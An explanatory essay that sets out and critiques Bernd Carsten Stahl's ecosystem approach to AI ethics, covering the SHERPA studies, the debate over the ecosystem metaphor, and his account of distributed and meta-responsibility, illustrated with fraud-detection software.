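# Bernd Carsten Stahl's ecosystem approach to AI ethics

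## What does Stahl propose, and why look beyond AI itself?

AI ethics is the study of what is good and bad in how people build and use AI, and of what people should do about it. Bernd Carsten Stahl, a professor at the University of Nottingham, thinks AI's harms and benefits come from a whole arrangement of companies, public bodies, users, rules and machines. He calls this arrangement an ecosystem, and he wants people to study and govern AI at that level. He thinks it is wrong to begin with the technology itself, as much of the field does when writers ask, for instance, whether a model treats groups of people fairly or whether anyone can explain its output.

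Stahl joined Nottingham's School of Computer Science in 2022, after twelve years as director of the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University. He works on computer ethics, information systems (the study of how organisations use computing) and responsible research and innovation (RRI). His profile on the University of Nottingham's *AI at Nottingham* pages lists the ecosystem metaphor as a particular current interest. RRI, an approach prominent in European research policy, aims to align research and innovation with society's needs and values. Britain's engineering research council summarises it in four verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

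An artefact is a single technical thing, such as a computer, a model or a piece of software. A socio-technical system consists of people, technology and social structures that work together and have to be understood together. One of Stahl's examples is software that scans CVs for an employer. The pattern-recognition model is an artefact. The system also includes the recruiter who relies on its ranking, the applicants who never learn how it ranked them, and the employer's hiring rules. An innovation ecosystem is a wider set of organisations and other actors that compete, cooperate and change together around a technology, place or industry. Stahl took that term from business researchers, who had borrowed it from biology.

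### SHERPA and the 2021 book

The evidence behind the proposal comes mostly from SHERPA, an EU-funded project that Stahl led, with eleven partners in six European countries. He and his colleagues wanted to know what people who work with AI mean by its ethical issues. As he reports in *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future* (2021), they looked for organisations in ten areas where AI is used: employee monitoring, government, agriculture, sustainable development, science, insurance, energy and utilities, communications and media, retail and wholesale trade, and manufacturing. For each case they interviewed at least two people, ideally a technical expert on the system and someone with managerial knowledge. They interviewed 42 people in total and reviewed one another's draft reports to keep the cases comparable.

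The organisations were most alert to issues that the press discusses and the law often already covers, such as bias, discrimination, privacy and data security. Their remedies were largely technical, such as anonymisation, secure storage and penetration testing (attacks that a firm orders on its own systems to find weak points). Several trained their staff, and many interviewees stressed human oversight. None of the organisations belonged to an industry association that tried to influence AI ethics, and none used a formal method for building human rights into its work. Stahl takes the results as a sign that European organisations treat AI ethics very seriously, but admits that the sample is too small to support such a broad claim. The sample is probably also skewed, since organisations that let ethicists question their staff are likely to care more about ethics than most. *Research and Practice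 of AI Ethics* (Ryan, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021) uses the same ten cases to compare the issues that scholars classify in the academic literature with those that organisations meet in practice.

SHERPA also ran a Delphi study, a method in which researchers question experts over several rounds to find where they agree. The team asked 250 experts for the three most important ethical or human rights issues that AI or big data raises. Only 93 of them engaged with the survey, and 41 gave usable answers. The researchers merged these answers with the case-study findings into a list of 39 issues.

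Stahl sorts the list into three groups. Twelve of the issues arise from machine learning, because these systems need a lot of data and nobody can fully trace or predict what they do. They include privacy, poor data, bias, lack of transparency and physical harm. Another 26 concern what he calls living in a digital world, including lost jobs, concentrated economic power, damage to democracy, military use and the environment. The third group covers metaphysical issues, which are questions about the nature of mind and of human beings. Only one item on the list, the "awakening" of AI, belongs to this group, and Stahl adds machine consciousness, autonomous moral agents, superintelligence, the singularity and changes to human nature from the wider debate.

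The exact counts are not very reliable. The list includes both "power asymmetries" and "unequal power relations", and someone else might well group informed consent with privacy, whereas Stahl puts it under the digital world. But the proportions are suggestive, since about two thirds of the ethical issues people attributed to AI are ones a society could have with many other digital technologies. The rest of Stahl's argument builds on this observation.

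Stahl gives little weight to general AI, meaning a machine with human-level intelligence in all areas, or to superintelligence, which would exceed people at most or all mental tasks. Writing in 2020, he was agnostic about whether anyone could ever build general AI. He called progress towards it "exceedingly slow" and did not expect to see it "during the coming decades", so he did not consider the metaphysical questions urgent. He kept them in the book because they are thought-provoking and because thinking about them requires people to be clearer about ideas that matter for existing systems, such as autonomy and responsibility. He thought that speculation about what a superintelligence would do mainly reflects the person speculating. He had not changed his mind by July 2021, when he wrote in a paper of "fictional artificial general intelligence".

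That forecast looks less plausible now. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Stahl's scheme also has no natural place for the fear that a very capable system might act against its operators. In the machine-learning group, safety means bodily harm from things like driverless cars, and superintelligence is listed among questions about consciousness and human nature. The closest practical entries, "problems of control and use of data and systems" and "unintended, unforeseeable adverse impacts", are very broad.

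Stahl proposes human flourishing as the goal for AI, because a list of worries does not provide one. The term comes from virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that concerns how a person should live. To flourish is to live well in society by using one's abilities, so people with different combinations of skills flourish in different ways. Stahl contrasts flourishing with two other purposes of AI, efficiency (usually for profit) and social control. The three can overlap. For example, a contact-tracing app in a pandemic is a tool of social control that may also save lives.

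Stahl has a good reason for wanting a standard that covers the purpose of a technology. Most AI ethics guidelines list principles, such as fairness or transparency, modeled on biomedical ethics. Medical researchers can usually assume that their goal, better health, is a good one, so their principles mainly regulate how they pursue it, but nobody can assume that the goal of an AI system is good.

It is less clear whether flourishing can decide hard cases. Stahl himself asks who would ever say that they wanted to use AI to limit it. After the book's launch, an audience member asked him about autonomous weapons, and SHERPA published his answer in *An ecosystem perspective on the ethics of AI and emerging digital technologies*. He wrote that he was sceptical of these weapons because being killed by one is incompatible with flourishing, but that an argument that they might shorten a war or deter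 an attacker would deserve careful consideration. That position is reasonable, but the standard of flourishing does not decide the case. In the same set of answers, he said he chose flourishing because it expresses the wish to let individuals and groups live according to their own design, and because it is compatible with other ethical theories. This openness makes flourishing easy to accept, but it leaves most of the hard choices to whoever applies it.

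Stahl turns to the idea of an ecosystem when he asks who should do what about the ethics of AI. He considers 39 issues and many possible remedies, from legislation to codes of conduct and testing tools. The interested parties include nearly everyone if "AI" is read broadly. He argues that matching issues to remedies and people one by one is impractical, partly because there are too many combinations, but more fundamentally because the parts depend on one another, so a change in one affects others. He therefore asks how people could shape the whole ecosystem so that it promotes flourishing. His recommendations follow from that question and concern the ecosystem's boundaries, its members' knowledge and adaptable governance.

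### From computer ethics to an ethics of digital ecosystems

The book explains why AI might need a systems view. Stahl made a more historical case in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI towards an ethics of digital ecosystems*, published online in July 2021 and in the 2022 volume of *AI and Ethics*. He compares computer ethics with the ethics of AI on scope, topics, theory, solutions and impact. Computer ethics got its name and its first textbook in the 1980s and remained largely academic. The ethics of AI took off in the mid-2010s, with companies, journalists and governments taking part. Stahl grants that one could plausibly read the ethics of AI as a branch of computer ethics, and claims only that the two discussions differ in practice, by degree and emphasis.

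Computer ethics and AI ethics have both had trouble defining their subject. In the early 1980s everyone knew what a computer was. By some point in the 2000s, so many consumer goods contained chips that the word "computer" no longer identified a distinct kind of device. The philosopher Terry Bynum, who had written an encyclopedia entry on "Computer Ethics" in 2001, retitled it "Computer and Information Ethics" in 2008. Stahl expects the term "AI" to become similarly unclear, and thinks it may have already. It is too broad because it covers everything from particular machine-learning techniques to general AI, but it also leaves out technologies that will shape AI's effects, such as quantum computing and the internet of things.

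The topics changed much less. In 1985 the editor of a special issue of the journal *Metaphilosophy* wrote that the central issue of computer ethics was computers replacing humans, above all in tasks that need judgement. Other issues included privacy, computer crime and responsibility for computer errors. All of these remain issues in the ethics of AI. Stahl does find some change. Computer ethicists argued a great deal about who should own code and content, and he thought subscription services such as Netflix had partly settled the matter in practice, while the right to profit from people's data remained in dispute.

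Privacy is the clearest example of an issue that persists. It was a concern in 1985, appeared in a well-known 1986 list of the issues of the information age (PAPA, for privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility), and was included in Bynum's 2001 entry. Machine learning raised it in a new form. Developers need large sets of training data, which may include personal records. They can also infer private facts without seeing any private record. In a 2009 study that Stahl cites in the book, researchers claimed to identify people's sexual orientation from their Facebook friendships. Stahl expects later digital technologies to raise the issue again because they will also process personal data.

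One could object that privacy harms now come about differently than they did forty years ago, which the unchanged word "privacy" can hide. A rule on who may open a file, for example, does not stop somebody from making a prediction without opening it. People who want to protect privacy therefore still have to know how the artefact works. Stahl would not deny this, since he says expressly that technologies are not value-neutral and that methods for designing values into a product remain valid.

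Computer ethics and AI ethics differ most in theory. Computer ethicists drew on the classic theories of duty, consequences and virtue, and occasionally on newer ones such as the ethics of care. Writers on AI rely heavily on lists of principles and draw much more on law, especially human rights law. The proposed remedies differ accordingly. Many computer ethicists wanted to make computing a profession like medicine, with its own codes and professional bodies. That idea has faded, and the newer discussion focuses more on legislation, regulators and international institutions. Both groups value education and methods for ethical design.

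Computer ethicists repeatedly had to ask whether the impact of computers justified a separate field, since no comparable field exists for cars or aeroplanes. James Moor famously answered that computers are logically malleable, meaning that people can use them in ways their designers never foresaw. Stahl observes that writers on AI seldom face this question because nearly everyone assumes the technology is enormously important.

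Stahl concludes from the comparison that both fields fixate on a particular artefact. He argues that ethical issues never arise from a technology alone. They come from how people use it in a particular setting, and the same technical features can raise different issues in different settings. He therefore thinks the next discussion should be about socio-technical innovation ecosystems, and he calls it an "ethics of digital ecosystems". Political participation and economic justice are easier to understand as features of a system than of a machine, and the broader focus allows for more remedies, including democratic participation and public debate. It would also bring in scholars of business and information systems, who know a lot about ecosystems but have said little about their ethics.

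### How well the argument holds

The historical comparison gives good support to the claim that many issues of AI are not unique to AI. It gives less support to the charge that AI ethics is fixated on the technology itself. By Stahl's own description, writers in the field already discuss employment, surveillance at work, political power, warfare and the environment, and they propose laws and new regulators. The fixation is mainly in the field's name. Stahl's answer is that names affect where effort goes, so lawmakers and standards bodies may miss the areas of greatest need if they organise their work around the concept of AI. This is plausible, though he gives no example of it happening.

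The comparison also doesn't favor ecosystems over other theories of systems. Stahl mentions complex adaptive systems and soft systems methodology before settling on ecosystems as "one suitable approach". He prefers ecosystems because policymakers already use the term and because he can draw on a large body of research on innovation ecosystems.

Stahl also called AI "currently a hype and an academic fashion" and thought it reasonable to expect that attention would peak and move to another topic. He expected the discussion of AI to continue for the foreseeable future, but the paper was partly meant to prepare for whatever topic came next. Five years later, no successor is apparent. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, published by The Next Web in October 2026, reports on the future spending commitments of five American technology companies. In November, the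 UN Secretary-General called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

A bad forecast about when AI will go out of fashion removes one motive for the change of subject, the wish to be ready for whatever comes next, but the main case for studying socio-technical systems doesn't depend on that timing. Stahl wrote that people can adopt the perspective "right now" and use it to understand AI, or computing generally. One could even argue that the longer AI stays at the centre, and the more of the economy it reaches, the less sense it makes to treat it as one kind of artefact.

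Stahl's claim about definitions is harder to defend. He writes that an advantage of the new perspective is that the question of how to define AI "loses its urgency". That may be true for a researcher, who can study how a hospital came to depend on diagnostic software without deciding whether the software counts as AI.

Legislators, however, have to define AI in order to regulate it. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system roughly as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition matters to anyone who sells software in Europe, because it largely determines whether they have duties under the Act and can be fined for neglecting them.

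However, the Act also partly fits Stahl's view. Once a product counts as an AI system, its heaviest obligations depend largely on the setting in which it is used, as he thinks they should. A system that helps decide who gets a loan or a university place carries duties that a spam filter does not. When the Act was still a proposal, Stahl noted in answers published by SHERPA that its high-risk category covered decisions about finance, education, law and access to public services, where AI can structure people's lives without their noticing.

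Stahl is more cautious in the book than in the paper. He writes that anyone who intervenes in an AI ecosystem must state clearly which concept of AI the intervention covers, and that the definition must fit the intervention's target. He advises people to use the term "AI" sparingly, to write "machine learning" when they mean machine learning, and to write something like "emerging digital technologies" when they mean more. This is sound advice for clear writing, but the broader phrase looks like a worse basis for law than "AI" because it is vaguer. Stahl himself says that what it covers keeps changing and that it would need its own definition.

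Stahl concedes that an ethics of ecosystems would still need what he calls delimitation, a statement of where the ecosystem begins and ends and who belongs to it. In practice, deciding what is part of an ecosystem may well be harder than deciding what counts as AI. A court can call an expert to examine a piece of software, but it is much less obvious what the expert would examine to decide whether a data supplier in another country, or the patients whose scans trained a model, belong to a hospital's AI ecosystem.

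## Does the word "ecosystem" mislead?

The word "ecosystem" came to AI policy from biology, by way of business strategy. Kœnig (2012) recounts in *Business Ecosystems Revisited* that the British scientist Arthur Tansley coined it in 1935 for a basic unit of ecology, the organisms in a place together with their environment. Almost sixty years later, the management consultant James Moore applied it to companies.

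Moore (1993), in *Predators and Prey*, asked managers to picture a "business ecosystem" of suppliers, partners and customers that may cross several industries. They had usually pictured competition as a fight for market share within one industry. The members of an ecosystem co-evolve, so a change in one alters the conditions to which the others must adapt, as with flowering plants and their pollinators. In one of Moore's cases, the early personal computer, Tandy tried to own its software, sold only through its own shops and discouraged independent magazines about its machines. Apple controlled its basic design and operating system but encouraged outside programmers, magazines and dealers. In 1979 Tandy sold about twice as much as Apple, but by 1982 Apple was ahead, with sales of $583.1 million against $466.4 million. Moore attributes this largely to the community that Apple had gathered around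 it.

Policymakers took up the word later. In *Responsible innovation ecosystems*, Stahl (2022) cites the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which proposes policies for an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust". The OECD recommended in 2019 that governments foster "a digital ecosystem for AI", and UNESCO asked for a digital ecosystem for ethical AI in a draft recommendation. In these phrases the word means little more than favourable conditions that a government can help to create, which is far from Tansley's meaning and somewhat different from Moore's.

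### What the features suggest about AI

Stahl takes his list of features from the business research and deliberately ignores the differences between "business", "digital" and "knowledge" ecosystems. The members of an ecosystem are interdependent. A hospital that uses diagnostic software relies on the developer, who relies on whoever supplies the scans and the computing power, so a problem that appears at the hospital may have its cause and remedy elsewhere. Members also co-evolve. Stahl's account of the rise of machine learning could illustrate this, though he does not use it as an example. In that account, the new algorithms needed large amounts of computing power and data, and AI gained broad social importance only when all three came together.

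Members of an AI ecosystem compete and cooperate at the same time. AI start-ups rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google while competing with them for customers, and a regulator who sees only the rivalry will overestimate the start-ups' independence. The ecosystem's boundaries are also open and unclear, since new members can enter and outside developments can change it. Stahl mentions quantum computing, a separate technology that could affect AI.

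Ecosystems are also nested, with smaller ones inside larger ones. Stahl therefore prefers to speak of AI ecosystems in the plural, which one can divide by region, technique or area of use, such as transport or healthcare. These divisions overlap, so a single company may belong to several. Finally, effects are non-linear, so a small change can have large and unexpected results. For instance, if a developer alters a model that thousands of products rely on, some of them may fail in ways nobody tested for.

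All this is true of AI, and most of it is also true of banking. Stahl tests the metaphor by diagramming the people and activities needed for algorithmic impact assessments, which are reviews meant to reduce the risk of biased or mistaken automated decisions. He finds non-linearity, interdependence, openness and unclear boundaries there, and takes this as support for the metaphor. This is weak evidence, because almost any policy that involves many organisations would pass the same test.

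The list of features is also not fully settled. Granstrand and Holgersson (2020), in *Innovation ecosystems*, reviewed 120 publications and their key references and found 21 more or less distinct definitions. Actors were the only component common to all 21. Collaboration or complementary contributions appeared in 16, co-evolution or a related idea in seven, and competition or substitutes in six. Most of these definitions do not require features that Stahl treats as central.

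### Did business researchers neglect ethics?

Stahl wants to bring ethics into research on innovation ecosystems because he thinks that research has mostly left it out. On 10 July 2021 he searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "innovation ecosystem" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and got 1,258 hits. Adding "ethic" to the search left nine, or 0.7%, and most of those did not focus on the ethics of innovation ecosystems.

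He then read the five most cited papers with the term in their titles. Two of them, Adner and Kapoor's study of the equipment that prints computer chips and an earlier article by Adner on strategy, consider only how firms can benefit from understanding their ecosystems. The other three also consider wider concerns. Zygiaris builds environmental sustainability into a model of smart cities. Rohrbeck and colleagues describe how a former state agency opened up its innovation, which raises questions about who gets access to knowledge. Carayannis and Campbell write of a "democracy of knowledge" at the level of national and international strategy. Stahl complains that these three papers give little guidance on how to build such concerns into a particular ecosystem.

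A simple search like this can show only that the word "ethics" is rare in the summaries of this research. The subject may be more common, because a paper can deal with sustainability, privacy or fairness without using the word, and three of the five papers Stahl lists touch on social concerns. He also didn't compare his figure with other areas of research. If research on supply chains or industrial clusters gave a similar figure, the neglect would be common to management research in general and would tell us little about ecosystems. The five papers date from 2006 to 2013, as one would expect of a list ranked by citations, so they are a poor guide to what people were writing in 2021.

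Stahl acknowledges that the exercise does not "prove" anything in a scientific sense. It does support the modest claim that the best-known papers offer little practical advice on ethics, which is enough to justify his attempt to supply some.

### Designed or evolved?

In 2016 Oh, Phillips, Park and Lee called the innovation ecosystem a "flawed analogy". They argued that natural ecosystems evolve, whereas people design innovation ecosystems. They also doubted that the term added much to older research on innovation systems, which already covered the institutions, firms and universities behind innovation in a country or region.

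Ritala and Almpanopoulou (2017), in *In defense of 'eco' in innovation ecosystem*, agree that people use the term loosely but think it worth keeping. They answer the point about design by arguing that organisations and technologies also evolve, and that this mixture of design and evolution makes the concept interesting. In their view, researchers should find out which parts of an ecosystem people engineered and which organised themselves. They add that a borrowed term need not closely match its original meaning. For example, management scholars call a firm "ambidextrous" if it can explore new ideas while exploiting old ones, although those activities are much less alike than a person's two hands.

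This seems a good reply for AI as a whole. Nobody designed the current arrangement of chip makers, laboratories, regulators and users, though people designed nearly every part of it. The reply works less well for a single company's platform, where one firm writes the rules. Kœnig points out that ecologists do not think an ecosystem has a controlling body, while control is a central concern for Moore. Kœnig would keep the idea of a business ecosystem but define it without reference to ecology.

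Ritala and Almpanopoulou also suggest that it may be best to keep "innovation ecosystem" for market-driven initiatives and to use more established concepts for public policy. This is awkward for Stahl, who, like the European Commission, uses "ecosystem" for public policy.

### Making power look natural

Stahl himself raises a more serious worry, that the metaphor makes the present arrangement of markets seem natural. If technologies simply evolve, people and organisations can only adapt to them, and it is easy to forget that political struggles produced the current economic order and could have produced another. He also warns of social Darwinism, the use of natural selection to justify social outcomes, which the Nazis took to its worst extreme.

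Moore's article shows how easily the metaphor can mislead. Near the end, Moore says a strictly biological metaphor stops being useful once conscious direction comes in, because social systems consist of people who make decisions. He also wants society to help the members of dying ecosystems move to healthier ones. Yet he concludes that it doesn't matter which ecosystems survive, so long as competition is "fierce and fair" and the fittest do. Stahl keeps the idea that an ecosystem may have to die, but he lets society choose which ones to support. This is an improvement because it replaces selection with a political choice that people can dispute.

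Critics of the technology industry have made the point about power more forcefully. In *Your platform is not an ecosystem*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, Maria (2022) objects to companies that use the word for products they own and control. The owner of an app store sets the terms on which programs compete and receives much of the money and data. Maria would call such places built environments, or even "plantations". The essay is mainly about corporate marketing and does not mention Stahl, but his vocabulary is open to a similar complaint. The business researchers he draws on call a dominant company a "keystone", which describes its importance to the others but leaves out the property rights and contracts that make it important.

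Ivakhiv's *In defense of ecological metaphor* (2021) replies to the media scholar Anthony Nadler, who had said that talk of a "news ecosystem" makes market trends look natural. Ivakhiv argues that ecosystems have no built-in goal, so nothing in ecology implies that competition leads to the flourishing of the whole. He adds that ecosystems also involve plenty of cooperation, and that political and economic decisions are part of the ecology of media. He is right about the science, but he locates the trouble in the word's popular connotations, which are what a minister or an executive is likely to hear.

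In *(AI)sland Ecologies*, Jiang (2023) acknowledges that Stahl knows the metaphor is "contested and ethically problematic", but objects that Stahl's goal of human flourishing treats ecosystems as existing for humans and subordinates everything else in them. Jiang prefers Indigenous island traditions, especially from the Pacific, in which people, animals, plants and minerals are related. This is mainly an objection to Stahl's moral standard, and it would still apply if he dropped the word "ecosystem". His standard can condemn damage to a river because people need the river, but it is less clear that it can condemn the damage for the river's own sake.

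Jiang also argues that talk of AI ecosystems hides what AI is physically made from, including lithium for batteries and the electricity and water that data centres use. This is odd, because Tansley's original concept drew attention to the exchange of materials between organisms and their surroundings. Kœnig similarly complains that Moore discusses communities of companies without the physical setting in which they develop. Stahl's features have the same gap, and the metaphor would be better in this respect if it were more ecological. The features describe relations among organisations, and none of them would lead a reader to ask where the electricity comes from, although the environment is on his list of ethical issues.

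### Can a system tell anyone what to do?

Even a perfect description of an ecosystem would not establish what anyone ought to do about it. Philosophers call this gap between facts and obligations the is-ought problem. Stahl accepts it, and remarks that an ethical analysis of an ecosystem in the Jurassic period would probably be meaningless. But he argues that facts still matter to ethics, because people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. He also notes that the many people who feel obliged to protect natural ecosystems rely on some further premise, such as a duty to future generations.

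Stahl's further premise is human flourishing, which he connects with the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's idea of a good life lived with and for others in just institutions. This solves the logical problem, but the "ought" then comes entirely from flourishing, and the description of the ecosystem only helps to show who could do what. Even if an ecosystem of companies selling surveillance tools were inventive, cooperative and resilient, Stahl would still have good reason to want it to end.

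Stahl is less careful about motives. When he asks why an innovation ecosystem should want to be responsible, he mentions its long-term survival and the moral nature of human action, and then assumes that the desire exists. But only an ecosystem's members have desires, and some of them may profit from irresponsibility.

Two German social theorists give reasons to doubt that ethics fits into systems theory at all. Niklas Luhmann described social systems as reproducing themselves according to their own logic. The economy, for example, turns payments into further payments. On this view, a moral demand on the economy is either a category mistake or is converted into a cost, such as a fine or a loss of customers. Jürgen Habermas held that systems approaches are largely incompatible with those that start from the life-world, the everyday world of shared experience in which moral reasoning is rooted.

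Stahl answers that social systems consist of human beings, whose moral views affect how the systems develop, so it seems plausible that one can bridge the gap. He admits that the question needs more work. His answer assumes what Luhmann denied, since Luhmann thought that social systems consist of communications and that people belong to the systems' environment. Stahl's appeal to practice is stronger. Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology and Enid Mumford's ETHICS method both brought a richer view of human behaviour into the study of systems. A fine that turns a moral demand into a cost may also change what a company does, even if nobody there has become more ethical.

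### Does Stahl need the word?

Stahl accepts most of these objections but keeps the word. He says that the metaphor is not "harmless or neutral" and that he uses it "only as a metaphor", not as a scientific description. These caveats show that he doesn't confuse companies with organisms, but they do little to help people who read the word in a policy document that omits them. The metaphor also has a larger role in his argument than "only" suggests, because he derives his requirements for intervening in an ecosystem partly from the features of ecosystems. He acknowledges that he has no empirical evidence that this way of thinking is productive.

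"Socio-technical system" would convey much of what "ecosystem" does. It already implies interdependence, and it doesn't suggest natural selection. Unclear boundaries, nesting and non-linear effects are familiar from systems theory generally. But the phrase conveys the relation among many independent organisations less well. Jacobides and co-authors, who study business strategy, argue that ecosystems let separate but interdependent organisations coordinate without full control from above. A separate word for that arrangement is useful because "socio-technical system" also covers cases that lack it, such as a recruiter using software to rank CVs.

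"Innovation system", the older term that Oh and colleagues defend, would probably fill most of this gap. Stahl's best reason for preferring "ecosystem" is still that decision-makers know the word, and he accepts that a more general reference to systems theory may suit other audiences. So the choice is mostly about communication, and his argument would still hold with a different word. If he keeps "ecosystem", he should say in each case who owns and controls the parts, because that is easiest to overlook with this metaphor.

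## Who is answerable in an ecosystem?

People may agree about who owns and controls the parts of an ecosystem but disagree about who must answer when something goes wrong. A hospital's diagnostic software might miss a tumour because the developer trained it on poor scans, because a radiologist relied on it too much, or because managers gave the radiologist too little time. In *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, Stahl (2023) asks where moral responsibility lies in such cases. His answer depends on a fairly detailed account of what responsibility is.

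### The parts of a responsibility relationship

Stahl traces the word "responsibility" to "response" and takes it to involve being able and willing to answer for something. A responsibility relationship links a subject, who is answerable, to an object, which the subject is answerable for. In a criminal trial, the subject is the offender and the object is the crime. Usually an authority, in this case the judge or jury, decides the consequences for the subject. The authority relies on norms, such as the criminal law, and can impose sanctions, which for Stahl include rewards as well as punishments.

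Responsibility can be legal or moral, or come with a role, such as being a teacher. The authority someone answers to may be a court, public opinion or their own conscience. People can take on a responsibility, or others can assign it to them. It can be prospective, covering what someone should look after from now on, such as a child, or retrospective, covering what has already happened, such as a car crash. The subject, meaning whoever is held responsible, has to meet certain conditions, such as being rational and able to react to sanctions.

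This model helps find the gaps in a promise. If a company says it will "use AI responsibly", it names a subject, but the object is vague and there is no authority except perhaps the company itself. A law that makes employers test their hiring software for bias every year, and lets a regulator fine those who don't, has all the main parts.

### Why an ecosystem cannot take the blame

The usual candidates for responsibility are developers, users, owners, regulators, legislators and sometimes the machine itself. Stahl writes that none of them is a convincing answer. This is too strong, since he later gives clear duties to several of them, but his argument only needs the weaker claim that none of them is a sufficient answer alone. Harm arises when people, technology and social structures interact, and one can rarely trace a particular outcome clearly to a single component. Yet most writers on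 AI ethics look for an individual, or sometimes a company, to hold responsible for a specific harm.

Harm may come from an ecosystem as a whole, but Stahl thinks it unlikely that an ecosystem could reasonably count as a responsible subject. Philosophers expect such a subject to be aware, to understand its position, to act rationally, to react to reward and punishment, and to have the power to change things. These conditions are hard to establish even for a human being, because they raise old questions about free will.

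Courts regularly hold companies responsible, even though companies, like ecosystems, don't have minds. A company has directors who decide on its behalf, records of what its staff knew, and money that a court can take. The suppliers, customers and regulators around a piece of software have no directors, records or money in common. So the bigger obstacle to holding an ecosystem responsible may be its lack of organisation, which people can change, rather than its lack of a mind.

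Stahl avoids requiring an ecosystem to act like a person by changing what "responsible" means when it describes one. An ecosystem is responsible if its structures make clear who has to answer for the uses of its technologies and their results, and help that person or organisation to do so.

He also gives a more demanding description, in which the responsibilities support one another and promote good and sustainable results. An ecosystem could meet the first description and fail the second. For example, a government might buy surveillance tools under contracts that state exactly which official or supplier answers for each part, and then use them to imprison its critics. Everyone would know who was answerable, but the authority would approve of the harm. The more demanding description is therefore the one that matters for ethics. It depends on a moral standard, which for Stahl is flourishing.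 In this paper he refers to "human and environmental wellbeing", which partly addresses Jiang's complaint that he values ecosystems only for what they do for people.

### Where meta-responsibility comes from

Stahl calls the work of coordinating all these duties meta-responsibility, a term he had used ten years earlier for research policy. *Responsible research and innovation* (Stahl, 2013) defined RRI as a "higher-level responsibility or meta-responsibility" that coordinates and aligns the processes, people and responsibilities involved in research, so that the results are desirable and acceptable. A scientist who studies medical records, for instance, may have duties to an ethics committee, an employer and a data-protection authority, and RRI is the attempt to make these duties work together.

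In *Research and innovation processes revisited* (2017), Timmermans, Yaghmaei and colleagues, including Stahl, developed a theory of "networks of responsibility" in industry, which describes how responsibility relationships interlock. *Meta-responsibility in corporate research and innovation*, a case study from the bioeconomy (industries that use biological resources), also takes up the 2013 idea. It starts from the complaint that RRI lacks a systematic way to describe, list and manage the responsibilities of companies' research units.

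In 2023 Stahl applied the old definition, still worded in terms of research, to AI ecosystems. This is a bigger step than it looks because much of AI is commercial. Public funders can refuse to pay for research that ignores RRI, which gives them some power to make researchers align their duties, but no single funder has similar power over the companies that build and use AI. Stahl says a working system of meta-responsibility would require a clear boundary, shared knowledge and adaptable governance, but these requirements don't specify who would align the duties.

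### Fraud detection in finance

Stahl's main example is software that learns from past cases of fraud and helps financial institutions detect new ones. A developer at the software company is responsible for the quality of the work, keeping to the schedule, cleaning the training data and working well with colleagues and customers. The developer may also be best placed to see that the software could disadvantage people because of their race or gender, so others might hold the developer responsible for minimising bias.

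The software company has to honour its contracts, obey the law and give its developers working conditions that let them do their jobs properly. A financial regulator sets and enforces expectations, and the company may have to meet some of those expectations through its developers' work.

These duties can support or conflict with one another. If the company sets a tight deadline, the developer may have to choose between meeting it and checking the data for bias. If the regulator asks for evidence that the software is fair, the developer has a good argument for more time. The company is both an authority that judges the developer's work and a subject that the regulator examines. The regulator answers to the government and, through it, to society. Everyone also has duties outside this ecosystem. For example, the developer may be a parent, and the company may sell to other industries.

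In this example, Stahl assigns no duties to the bank that buys the software, although the bank decides what happens to a customer whom the software flags. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that a company remains responsible for the systems it uses. He also leaves the customer out of the example. The following illustration, which does not come from Stahl, adds the bank's duties and the customer.

Suppose a nurse who has just moved to a new country applies for a bank account. The bank's fraud-detection software gives her application a high score, and the bank turns her down. She is honest, but her score is high because banks used to check newcomers more closely than others and so caught more of the fraud among them, which makes newcomers look riskier in the training data than they are. The developer tested the software for bias by race and gender, as the software company had asked, but not by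 length of residence. The company instructed banks in its manual to have a person review high scores. A bank employee reviewed hers but saw only the number. The regulator looked at the bank's overall refusal rate and found nothing unusual.

Everyone in this story can list their duties and show that they carried them out. When the nurse complains, the bank blames the software, and the company replies that the bank made the decision. One could add more duties to each list, but the nurse's main problem is that what she knows never reaches anyone who can fix the software.

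Meta-responsibility would mean working on the links between the lists. The bank would name someone with the power to reverse a refusal, and the company would make sure this person could see the main reasons for a score. The bank would report reversed refusals to the company, and the company would give the developer time to look for a pattern. The regulator would collect the same reports from all the banks that use the software, and could notice that several banks were turning away newcomers. Everyone would keep their existing duties. Some of these links are new duties, which Stahl's definition allows because it covers "existing and novel" responsibilities.

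But to find the pattern, the bank might have to share details about its customers that it also has a duty to protect. Different people's duties can conflict. Aligning them sometimes means deciding which should take priority, and Stahl gives no rule for that decision.

### From companies to ecosystems

In *From Corporate Digital Responsibility to Responsible Digital Ecosystems*, Stahl (2024) seeks a better theoretical basis for corporate digital responsibility. This is the idea that an organisation's involvement with digital technology gives it moral, social and environmental responsibilities as well as economic ones. He thinks the ecosystem metaphor describes digital technologies well but "clashes with traditional conceptions of responsibility", the same dilemma as in the 2023 paper.

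Stahl now discusses responsibility "of, in and through" digital ecosystems. In the terms of the earlier paper, responsibility *in* an ecosystem would be its members' duties, such as the developer's duty to clean the data. Responsibility *through* an ecosystem would be what members can achieve with each other's support, as when the bank's reports let the developer correct a bias. Responsibility *of* an ecosystem is difficult because the ecosystem is not a subject that anyone can punish or persuade.

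The 2024 paper also makes the stronger claim that people need a concept of responsible digital ecosystems before they can successfully assign responsibilities in digital settings. This seems doubtful, because Meta and YouTube recently lost a landmark trial over social media addiction, and the court probably did not need such a concept to reach its result. The concept more plausibly helps in cases like the nurse's, where everyone met their duties but none of those duties covered the harm.

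### Who answers for AI addiction?

Stahl, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Big tech, the state, or you?*, apply the approach to one possible harm, addiction to generative AI. They compare it with other addictions, including substance addictions, and propose a responsible AI ecosystem that distributes accountability among governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society. They give the companies a key role because the companies stand to gain most. They also warn that companies that avoid their responsibilities may face serious consequences later, as tobacco and pharmaceutical companies did.

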